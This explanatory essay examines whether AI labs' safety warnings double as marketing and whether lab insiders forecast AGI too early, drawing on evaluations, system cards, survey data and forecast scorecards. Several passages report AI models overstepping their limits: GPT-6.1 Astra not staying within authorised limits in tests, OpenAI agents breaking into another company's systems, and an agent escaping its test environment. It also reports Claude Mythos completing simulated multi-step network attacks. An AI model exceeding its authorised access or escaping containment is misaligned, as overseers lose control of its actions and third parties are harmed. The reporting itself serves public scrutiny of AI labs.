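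In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety precautions for the largest models. Their opposition suggests that a lab can call for regulation in general and lose little, because it can still fight each bill. This weakens the defenders' further argument that no company would invite regulation as a sales trick. The opposition also counts against the view of some critics that the labs want strict rules to keep out competitors.

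### The warning about Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic issued a warning that outsiders could partly check. It called its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, "strikingly capable at computer security tasks" and gave only selected companies access, so that they could prepare their defences before others had similar tools.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes an independent test of the model. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level security puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network in which a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged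 16.

Mythos failed on a second simulation, of an industrial site. In May the institute tested a newer version, which finished the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial site in three of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Each version had only ten attempts at the company network, so the rise from three to six could easily be luck. The success on the industrial site is more informative because no model had completed that simulation before.

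Sceptics pointed out that the test's simulated networks had no defenders and that it didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms. The institute therefore couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target. Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, concluded that it was still unclear whether the model was the fundamental threat that Anthropic claimed. Quinn also wrote that Mythos was powerful on isolated tasks but struggled more with long attacks. Its success rate was lower on long attacks, but the institute found that they were also where it had improved most over earlier models.

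The developer Simon Willison (2026) thought the results backed up Anthropic's claims. He also passed on the observation that Mythos did better the more computing the testers paid for, so a company that wants to be safe may have to spend more on searching for its own weaknesses than attackers will. If so, that supports the advertising theory, because even an accurate warning about Mythos would give companies a reason to buy a lot of it.

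The restriction itself is harder to assess. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had improved faster than the institute's already revised forecast, in which cyber capabilities doubled every 4.7 months. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public. Either Anthropic was more cautious than necessary or OpenAI took a risk that Anthropic wouldn't, and the test scores aren't enough to tell which.

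Anthropic lost something by holding Mythos back, though only the company can say how much. In October Amodei wrote that it had kept the model from general release from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a software developer who thinks the warnings are marketing, quotes this remark and adds that an unauthorised group got into Mythos on the day of the announcement. But four months without general sales would be an expensive form of advertising, and the independent results mean that Anthropic was warning about a real capability, even if nobody has shown that the model could defeat good defences.

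### Why a lab may prefer to be just below the line

A lab can issue a general warning with little consequence for itself, but formally finding that one of its models has crossed a safety threshold can be a heavy burden, because the lab's own policy then requires stronger security, more tests or limits on who may use the model. Labs therefore have a reason to understate what a model can do, even though they also have reasons to boast about it.

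In an invented example, admitting that a model has crossed a danger threshold costs a lab $300 million in safeguards and lost sales. If the lab falsely denies it, it has a 5% chance of losing $2 billion in lawsuits and cancelled contracts, an average loss of $100 million. A lab that knew its model had crossed the threshold would therefore save an average of $200 million by denying it. If outside testers raised the chance of that loss to 20%, the average loss would rise to $400 million, and denial would cost the lab $100 million more than admission.

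Real decisions are rarely so cynical, because the evidence is often unclear. In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a threshold for AI research, which its policy defined as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. According to its system card, the model did so well on most of the automated tests that the tests could no longer rule this out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought better software around the model could make it a replacement for such a researcher within three months, so Anthropic concluded that it hadn't reached the threshold.

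The respondents knew the work and had used the model, which makes them better judges than most outsiders. But they worked for the company that stood to lose from a "yes", and many probably held its shares. They also had to decide what counts as replacing a person. A model that needs checking once a day might qualify for one respondent but not for another. The sample was also small. Even if 17% of the company's researchers would have said yes, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about one time in 20.

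Anthropic had less to gain from this decision than the invented lab did, because it had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Such a promise probably protects against biased judgement better than asking staff to be impartial.

A narrow definition can give a lab as much freedom in how it describes danger as a vague one. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in another system card that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged the model to be below its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Both statements can be true if the model helps with known weapons but not new ones. Read alone, the threshold judgment makes the model seem much safer than the warning does.

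It also matters how a lab treats a model when it can't tell how dangerous the model is. In February OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" risk in cybersecurity as a precaution, without proof that the model had reached that level. A rule like that adds safeguards even when the evidence is weak, whereas a lab that waits for proof saves the money it would have spent on them.

### Two decisions about Astra

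OpenAI's highest category is "Critical". Under the 2025 version of its policy, a model reaches this category for cybersecurity if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, not just before release. An internal group advises, management decides and a board committee oversees them, so nobody outside OpenAI has to agree.

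According to Reuters, OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it paused internal work that didn't meet its stricter controls. OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and OpenAI limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers.

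OpenAI gave up some things for the designation, including the paused work and customers who wanted what the public version refuses to do. But once made, the designation delayed the launch very little, and at the launch OpenAI also advertised Astra as the best model for cybersecurity. This gives critics of criti-hype a very strong example of one capability serving as both a warning and a selling point. The designation could still be accurate, and a lab that wanted only the publicity could have claimed the skill without accepting the restrictions.

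OpenAI's decision to halt the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, is much harder to explain as advertising. It did so because of concerns from its own researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. Few customers want an agent that ignores instructions, so publicising this fault made the product sound worse.

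Shelving GPT-6.1 probably cost OpenAI about a month of sales of an improved model, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI's revenue is about $70 billion a year, or almost $6 billion a month, so if GPT-6.1 would have increased sales by 5%, the company gave up about $290 million. The true figure could be far from that. OpenAI also avoided a risk, because its agents had already broken into another company's systems in July, and a second such incident could have cost it more than the delay did. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI believed its own test results, but weaker evidence that it would put safety ahead of revenue when the two conflict.

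### The calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, a few days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, while President Trump complained that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger. Agreeing committed Altman and Musk to almost nothing, because nobody had yet said how much companies should slow down.

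Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, argued that Amodei's call for a slowdown was never likely to bind anyone. His subtitle refers to "civilized self-deception", so Amodei may have believed every word. Goertzel has spent decades trying to build AGI and thinks the fear of extinction is badly mistaken, so he has his own reasons to dislike a slowdown.

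Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejected a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but said the industry should "slow down enough to navigate it safely". Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and began moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

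Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial", since American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, it would be giving up half its lead. But customers noticed no gap, because Anthropic had released new versions of its two strongest models on 9 November and the delay affects a product that would not have been on sale for months anyway.

Investors didn't treat the announcement as bad news. Anthropic had listed on the stock market on 19 November, raising a record $81 billion. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI, put the rise at 15.9% by the close. Much of the rise may have had nothing to do with the essay. Tech Trenches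 points out that the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its indexes that day, which forced many funds to buy it.

Other companies' share prices are a better hint of how investors read the essay. Amodei mentioned that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own for security reasons, and that Claude had made this faster. Mynavi News reports that the passage attracted attention and that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. At least some investors apparently concluded from an essay about danger that Claude could replace business software. This is the advertising effect that critics describe, whether or not Amodei wanted it.

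Tech Trenches also argues that every warning in 2026 came close to a launch or a financing event, and that Amodei's September essay appeared ten days before a new model and his November essay 11 days after the stock listing. The post lists four such events between September and November: model releases on 22 September and 9 November, the publication of Anthropic's prospectus on 26 October, and the listing. Of the 91 days in those three months, 70 were within 11 days of at least one of these events. Two essays published on random days in that period would therefore both have fallen that close to an event about 59% of the time. This makes the timing weak evidence, and Coxon's resignation explains the September date at least as well.

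The blog's better point is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule. Anthropic had already disclosed in its October prospectus that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month, and had listed the delay as a risk to investors. Companies can get into legal trouble for false statements in a prospectus, so the delay is probably real. But by November Anthropic was presenting a delay it had already decided on as a new sacrifice.

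OpenAI made its own announcement on the same day. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits that labs could raise as safety methods improved. They didn't say where the first limit should be or who would check it. They said OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". The pause followed an agent's escape from its test environment. It is weaker evidence of OpenAI's convictions than a pause before any accident would have been, because even a careless company might have to stop after one.

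OpenAI suggested basing the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's published scores come from its private code, so outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that labs' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. If regulators used perplexity alone, a lab could make its models much more capable without appearing to approach the limit.

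### Whom a slowdown would favour

Amodei wants a law that would require risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside the labs, and would let the authorities block unsafe models. Large labs could afford to comply more easily than small ones. If compliance cost $200 million, that would be about 0.25% of what Anthropic raised in November, but 10% of what a rival with $2 billion had raised. Because the law would cover only labs at or near the frontier, it would spare most start-ups but burden those about to catch up.

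One of his proposals would probably hurt Anthropic more than its rivals. He wants labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic invited researchers from METR to study its work, and they estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Tech Trenches reports that the researchers attributed about 80% of the increase to Anthropic's own use of AI. A lab that gets so much help from its newest models has the most to lose from waiting. Companies that want to shut out competitors don't usually ask for a rule that slows the leader. However, Anthropic is trying only a 14-day wait for now, at most a quarter of what it wants the law to require. During that wait it will still use new models for safety research, and it decides for itself which research counts as safety.

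A lab that is behind has a simpler reason to favour a slowdown. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November Alexandr Wang, who now runs AI at Meta, warned that people could lose control of superintelligence and called for the whole industry to change course. If every lab slowed down, Meta would have more time to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. He may still be right, and his warning can't be dismissed as the company's usual marketing, because Meta's leaders had spent years playing down such fears.

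A company's public statements can be checked against what it asks for in private. According to Tech Trenches, Politico reported in October on a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to Congress. The bill would have let the government ask a court to halt a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state safety laws. Amodei's essay six weeks later proposed much broader powers and said states should be free to pass stricter rules. Anthropic may have changed its mind after criticism, and one of its policy staff had said within days that it would revise the section on state laws. If its lobbyists now support a bill as strict as the essay's proposals, that will be stronger evidence than the essay that Anthropic wants such rules.

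Anthropic could also make its promises easier to check. The outside evaluators who already work there could confirm the original training date and inspect the records of which research used a new model during the 14 days. They could also decide when security was good enough to start training again. A company that mainly wanted good publicity would be reluctant to hand over that decision, because the evaluators might say no when a delay would be expensive.

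Anthropic has promised to extend the delay if its safeguards aren't ready by January. If it starts training on schedule, outsiders will learn little about its motives, since a sincere company that had finished the safeguards and a cynical one that had merely waited would both do this. If it extends the delay while losing customers to a rival, the theory that its warnings are advertising will be much harder to defend.

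## Whether people with a stake forecast AGI sooner, and whether they forecast worse

People who run AI labs usually expect AGI much sooner than outsiders do. In January 2025 Dario Amodei said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be better than almost everyone at almost everything. In the spring of 2026 the median expert on a large forecasting panel expected AGI in 2050. Lab staff may give early dates because they profit from them. They may also have taken the job because they already expected AGI soon, or they may know something that outsiders don't.

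These explanations predict different things, at least in principle.

| What to look at | If the cause is incentive | If the cause is self-selection | If the cause is better information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates after someone joins a lab | Move earlier | Stay the same | Move either way, depending on what they see |
| Dates after someone gives up a stake | Move later | Stay the same | Stay the same at first |
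| Anonymous answers | Later than public ones | Same as public ones | Same as public ones |
| Accuracy | Too early | Too early, unless the field as a whole expects AGI too late | Better than outsiders' |

Motivated reasoning makes the causes harder to tell apart, because it affects anonymous answers as much as public ones. More than one cause can also influence the same person.

### Old predictions and a spreadsheet error

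Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. The dates varied widely, but just over a third fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. One cynical explanation is that a researcher who says "20 years" gets credit for working on something important and will probably have retired before anyone can prove the forecast wrong.

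Another suspicion is that people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala tested this on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy. Only 12 of them, or 22%, predicted AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the gaps between the two dates had been spread evenly over 60 years, about 17% would have been that close by chance. *The Maes-Garreau Law*, by the research project AI Impacts, used a different test on a later version of the data. If people fitted their predictions to their own lifetimes, older people should have predicted much shorter waits, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was only -0.017. The hope of escaping death doesn't seem to have influenced the dates much, though these tests can't detect the influence of a salary or shares.

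Armstrong and Sotala's paper is better known for concluding that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced this result to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction rested on unexplained expert judgement, not whether the predictor was an expert. Several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions. AGI researchers put AI 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists.

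In AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the median date predicted since 2000 was 2033 among AGI researchers, 2051 among other AI researchers, 2031 among futurists and 2101 among everyone else. The samples were small, with 13 statements from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, and six each from futurists and everyone else. A colleague had sorted people into these groups quickly, partly from his own knowledge of the field.

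Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, examined why AGI researchers expected AGI 18 years sooner than other researchers did. *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) considers self-selection, better information and the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. The planning fallacy should shorten every predicted wait by a similar fraction. Self-selection should make AGI researchers' dates look like the early part of the other researchers' range. Better information might narrow the range of AGI researchers' dates. Grace found that all three explanations roughly fitted the data.

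AI Impacts nevertheless argued that self-selection was probably making experts' dates too early, perhaps by decades, and took the gap between the two groups of researchers as a rough upper limit on the bias. Making the full correction in 2015 would have moved the AGI researchers' date from 2033 to 2051. It now seems doubtful that this would have been an improvement, because in July 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, was October 2032 for the first general AI system. Nobody can check either date yet, but AI has advanced so much since 2015 that there is now a stronger case that the AGI researchers gave earlier dates because they were better informed.

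### What surveys can say about lab staff

These collections over-represent people who like making predictions in public, a fault that surveys avoid. Surveys have found large differences between groups, some of which are hard to explain by financial interest. For example, in a 2016 survey of AI researchers that Grace led, respondents from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, while respondents from North America expected it in 74.

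Grace, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues ran a much larger version in October 2023, and its median date for the same milestone was 2047. They surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and most groups they checked had responded at similar rates. But publishing at a conference doesn't show that a researcher has a stake, and the headline figures combine answers from people at universities and companies.

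*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds of a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting. The 339 experts were 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Murphy and her colleagues compared each pair of groups on every forecast that clearly measured progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. On this evidence, people in the industry expect much the same AI progress as academics do.

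However, only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If answers to a question had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the average answer of those 20 would have to differ from that of the other 319 respondents by about 16 points for the survey to reliably detect the difference.

Employees of the top AI labs also responded less often than other experts, making up 18% of those first invited but only 8% of those who responded. The institute gave their answers extra weight, which raised their share to 16%, and its main results hardly changed. But the weighting couldn't have changed them much, because even if lab staff's answers were 20 points higher than everyone else's, raising their share by eight points would move the average by only 1.6 points. Weighting also can't correct for any difference in views between the lab staff who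 found time for the 44-minute survey and those who didn't.

Effective altruists were over-represented instead, at 28% of respondents compared with 14% of those invited. Reducing their weight made no meaningful difference either.

The panel gave its date for AGI in a later round, in April and May 2026, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). To meet the round's definition of AGI, an AI system on public sale must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person. More than half the panel must also agree that such a system exists.

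The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does, an even chance of happening by 2050. The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't, someone who gave exactly those answers would think AGI more likely than not only from about 2057. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments, gave 2047 instead of 2050. The published summary doesn't give separate dates for lab staff.

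The gap between 2050 and the labs' dates is therefore partly a difference in definition. OpenAI's leaders were willing to talk about an AGI era in September 2026 while their model still needed plenty of human help and would have failed the panel's test.

### People whose stakes changed

If incentives produce short timelines, people who give up their stake should start giving later dates. Daniel Kokotajlo is the best-known test case. In 2021, before he joined OpenAI, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a detailed forecast of rapid progress. In November 2023, while he worked there, he said in a written debate that he expected AI to be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs within about four years. He resigned in April 2024 and risked his shares by refusing to sign a non-disparagement clause. A year later he published *AI 2027*, which again forecast rapid progress.

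His timelines were short before he had the shares, while he held them and after he put them at risk, so OpenAI's money probably isn't why he expected AGI soon. But he didn't have to give up his stake, because after a public outcry OpenAI dropped the clause and said it wouldn't cancel former employees' vested shares. He also has a new stake, because he now runs a forecasting group that is famous for short timelines.

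Geoffrey Hinton had thought AGI was 30 to 50 years away or more, but when he left Google in May 2023 he gave five to 20 years. Incentives would predict the opposite change. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his equity had vested, but his warning was about danger, so his resignation is only weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

Other forecasters have gained a stake. Ege Erdil, then at the research organisation Epoch AI, took part in the same 2023 debate as Kokotajlo and estimated that the same milestone was about 40 years away. In April 2025 he and Matthew Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. By then Erdil expected AI to be able to replace remote workers in about 2045, roughly 18 years earlier than his previous answer. That was still decades later than many people in the industry expected, even though he was about to ask customers and investors to put money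 into automation.

Forecasters without a new company also moved their dates earlier, so the company may not explain all of the 18-year shift. Ajeya Cotra stayed at Open Philanthropy and moved her median from about 2050 to 2040 between 2020 and 2022. The median in Grace's surveys moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds that company leaders, researchers and forecasters all shortened their estimates. If a hypothetical forecaster joined a lab in 2022 and moved his date 15 years earlier, while similar outsiders moved theirs 13 years earlier, the job could explain only two of the 15 years.

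A change in belief can also cause a change in stake, because someone who has just become convinced that AGI is close has a reason to join a lab, or to resign and warn people. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024, after OpenAI had dismissed him, that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", and he started an investment fund to act on views like this. The fund gave him a stake in his forecast, but he may have started it because he believed the forecast.

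A better test would use a lab's lists of names to compare people it hired with people it almost hired, asking both groups when they expect AGI, once before the hiring decision and once after.

### Forecasts that have come due

The table below scores public forecasts, including those by sceptics, as of the end of November 2026. The wording of each forecast matters because speakers often hedged. Murphy and colleagues collected most of the statements by Musk, Altman and Hassabis, and Amodei's from January 2025, but didn't score them.

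| Speaker and date | Words used | Stake at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | Of a text-trained model and what happens to objects on a table that someone pushes: "it's never gonna learn about this" | Led AI research at Meta; favoured another method | Wrong: models answered such questions by 2023 |
| Elon Musk, December 2024 | "Increasingly likely" that AI will surpass "any single human by the end of 2025" | Owned xAI | Wrong |
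| Gary Marcus, January 2025 | "We will not see artificial general intelligence this year" | Reputation as a critic | Right on most definitions |
| Demis Hassabis, January 2025 | "Close to solving" a famous mathematics problem; "a year or year and a half" | Runs Google DeepMind | DeepMind missed the date |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | Runs Anthropic, which sells coding tools | Wrong for the industry as a whole |
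| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | "Mid-2025 agents will score 85% on SWEBench-Verified" | Reputation; donations | Wrong: the best score was about 75% |
| Sam Altman, October 2025 | A goal of "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" | Runs OpenAI | Met, by OpenAI's own definition and judgement |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI "in late 2026 or early 2027" | Sells AI | Almost due |
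| Dario Amodei, January 2025 | By 2026 or 2027, AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | Runs Anthropic | Open until the end of 2027 |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AGI "will probably get developed" during Trump's second term | Runs OpenAI | Open until January 2029 |
| Yann LeCun, January 2025 | Within five years, "nobody in their right mind would use" today's language models | Worked at Meta | Open until 2030 |
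| Demis Hassabis, August 2025 | AGI "maybe in the next five to 10 years" | Runs Google DeepMind | Open until 2035 |
| Andrej Karpathy, October 2025 | AGI is about "a decade away" | Ran an education start-up | Open until about 2035 |

Most of the forecasts that lab leaders got wrong were too early. Musk said at Davos in January 2026 that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest, which was at least a year later than he had forecast before. Amodei's forecast about code is harder to score because he didn't say whose code he meant. He later said it had come true at Anthropic and some of its customers by October 2025. But Anthropic's published figure for May 2026 was "more than 80%", even though the company uses its own model more than almost anyone else does.

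Anthropic's forecast, the one most worth following, was for systems that would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology and engineering. AI's recent results in mathematics wouldn't meet that description on their own, and someone will need to decide before the spring what evidence from the other disciplines would count.

The *AI 2027* team published grades of its own scenario in February 2026 and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, something the team expected two years after publication would take about three. A team trying to flatter itself would probably have reported a higher number. In 2025 the team moved its expected dates later, and in 2026 it moved them somewhat earlier again.

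Marcus correctly forecast that AGI wouldn't arrive in 2025, though the same forecast would have been right in every year so far. He made riskier forecasts in 2022, when he listed five things that AI wouldn't be able to do by 2029. One was turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, and OpenAI's proofs in Lean suggest that he may be wrong about it. His forecast that AI won't be able to cook in a stranger's kitchen still looks safe. Karpathy hasn't withdrawn his forecast that AGI is a decade away. But he told Patel in October 2025 that agents couldn't yet do an employee's job, and a few months later he wrote that, within weeks, agents had gone from doing about 20% of his programming to about 80%.

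A table like this is unfair to people with short timelines because it exposes their errors first, even if people with long timelines forecast just as badly. If somebody says AGI will arrive in 2025, we know by January 2026 whether they were wrong, but if somebody says 2060 and the truth is 2032, we won't know until 2032. Benchmarks are a fairer test because a forecast of next year's score can be too high or too low, and either error shows up within a year.

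Forecasters with less at stake have mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel for *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed, about five years early, though the set had only 15 problems, so this took just five correct answers. The institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

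The panel's forecast for FrontierMath was just as inaccurate. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on the benchmark's three easier tiers by 2030, but GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier in September 2026.

METR's time horizons show the same pattern. They measure how long a software task, timed by how long it takes a human, a model can complete at a given success rate. In spring 2026 the median expert expected the horizon for 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and eight hours in about 2030. Before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos at 3.1 hours. If the horizon kept doubling about every four months, the rate the UK AI Security Institute estimated in May, it would pass eight hours around the end of 2026.

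Experts haven't always been too cautious. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 essay by Scott Alexander, reviewed the forecasts that 352 researchers made for 32 milestones in Grace's 2016 survey and judged them "just right" overall. Having no stake doesn't guarantee caution or accuracy. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. 80,000 Hours points out that these superforecasters knew little about AI and had already been wrong about how fast the computing power used in training would grow.

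Among forecasts that have come due, the insiders' wrong ones were mostly too early, often by a year or so, while the panel's wrong ones on benchmarks were too late, sometimes by several years. But the two groups rarely forecast the same thing, and benchmarks are easier for AI than jobs are. The closest to a direct comparison is on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems of which people have solved one. Hassabis's deadline for one of them passed in mid-2026. The panel's median expert gave only a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2030. In June 2025 the president of the institute that awards the prizes said AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about them. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a claim about the Navier–Stokes problem, which DeepMind had been working on. If mathematicians accept it, Hassabis was much closer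 on the date than most of the experts, though wrong about his own company.

### What forecasters want when no money is involved

A professor who owns no shares in an AI company still wants people to think she is well informed. In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), the economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen worked out how this wish can distort a forecast.

Suppose everyone expects AGI in 20 years. The professor's own research points to eight years, and she thinks her research is just as reliable as the common view. Her honest estimate is the midpoint, 14 years. If she announces 14, an audience that trusts her will infer that her research pointed to eight. When AGI arrives, the audience will judge her by how close her research was.

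She expects AGI in 14 years, so she wants them to think her research pointed to 14 years. To give that impression, she must announce 17, the midpoint between 14 and the common view of 20. This moves her forecast three years toward the common view to protect her reputation, even though she cares about being right.

Ottaviani and Sørensen show that if the audience knows forecasters do this, forecasts become vague rather than biased, much as in Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk.

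Forecasters who compete for attention have the opposite incentive, because they can gain by making a forecast that few others make. Suppose ten commentators all privately give AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the 2030s, a 30% chance in the 2040s and a 20% chance in the 2050s, and those who name the right decade will split the fame equally. If nine of them say the 2030s and the tenth agrees, he has a 50% chance of getting a tenth of the fame, so his expected share is 5%. If he says the 2050s instead, he has a 20% chance of getting all of it, so his expected share is four times as large, even though he thinks that decade is the least likely.

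This stops when five commentators have chosen the 2030s, three the 2040s and two the 2050s, because each can then expect 10% and nobody gains by switching. A listener would think the ten commentators disagreed, even though they all believe the same thing.

Both pressures probably affect AI forecasters, and the first can make forecasts either earlier or later. People in a lab may commonly expect AGI in three years, while those in a university department expect it in 30, so the same desire to look sensible would make a lab researcher's forecast earlier and a professor's later. There is also no outcome yet to judge AGI forecasts against, so a forecaster's reputation depends on whether colleagues find the number reasonable, which strengthens the pressure to agree with them.

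### Forecasts shielded from incentives

The institute's panel tries to remove these pressures by paying for accuracy. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the most accurate can win prizes. The prizes depend on a scoring rule that rewards honesty. A common one penalises a forecaster by the square of the gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who believes that an event has a 30% chance and says so can expect a penalty of

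0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21.

If she says 60% instead, she can expect

0.3 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.7 × 0.6² = 0.30.

Any number other than 30% will raise her expected penalty, so she does best by telling the truth.

A prize of this size is worth far less than a million dollars of shares, but it doesn't need to outweigh them, because the paper publishes medians and quotes its experts anonymously. One person's exaggeration wouldn't raise a share price or impress a colleague. Privacy probably does more than the prize to keep the answers honest, though neither does much to prevent motivated reasoning.

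Paying for accurate AGI forecasts is harder because forecasters don't want to wait until 2050 for a prize. The institute therefore settles some questions according to what its own panel thinks at a later date. This gives those questions a definite answer, but it also rewards experts for predicting their colleagues' opinions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's first survey of its expert panel asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the original report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would have given the same answer while thinking there was no chance that "rapid" would be the most common choice. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out the problem.

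The panel's experts had good reason to be honest, but some relied on claims from people with a great deal to gain. Those who thought AI likely to help solve a Millennium Prize Problem most often cited Hassabis's statement that DeepMind was close. Others gave lower forecasts partly because lab leaders had been wrong before, and one called Amodei's forecast about code "a fantastic dud".

The panel involved parties with a stake in its results too. Open Philanthropy, which worries about AI risk, helped fund it. Arvind Narayanan, who has built much of his recent reputation on arguing that change will be slow, co-wrote the paper. Having both involved gives some protection against a one-sided survey.

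Forecasters who bet publicly lose money when they are wrong. At the end of 2024 Marcus bet Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on preparing for AGI, that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. If Marcus loses, he will give $2,000 to charity, and if Brundage loses, he will give $20,000. Brundage would have to be about 91% sure of winning to expect to break even. But both men also gain attention from the bet, which may matter more to them than the money.

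The most direct way to measure shading would be to ask lab staff the same questions twice, once in an anonymous survey and once under their own names. If they consistently gave earlier dates under their own names, the difference would show how much their audience affects what they say. The institute could also ask them to forecast benchmark results that will be known within a year. If their anonymous forecasts were more accurate than everyone else's, outsiders would have good reason to take their dates for AGI more seriously.

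## What law, audits and outside evaluators do to keep claims accurate

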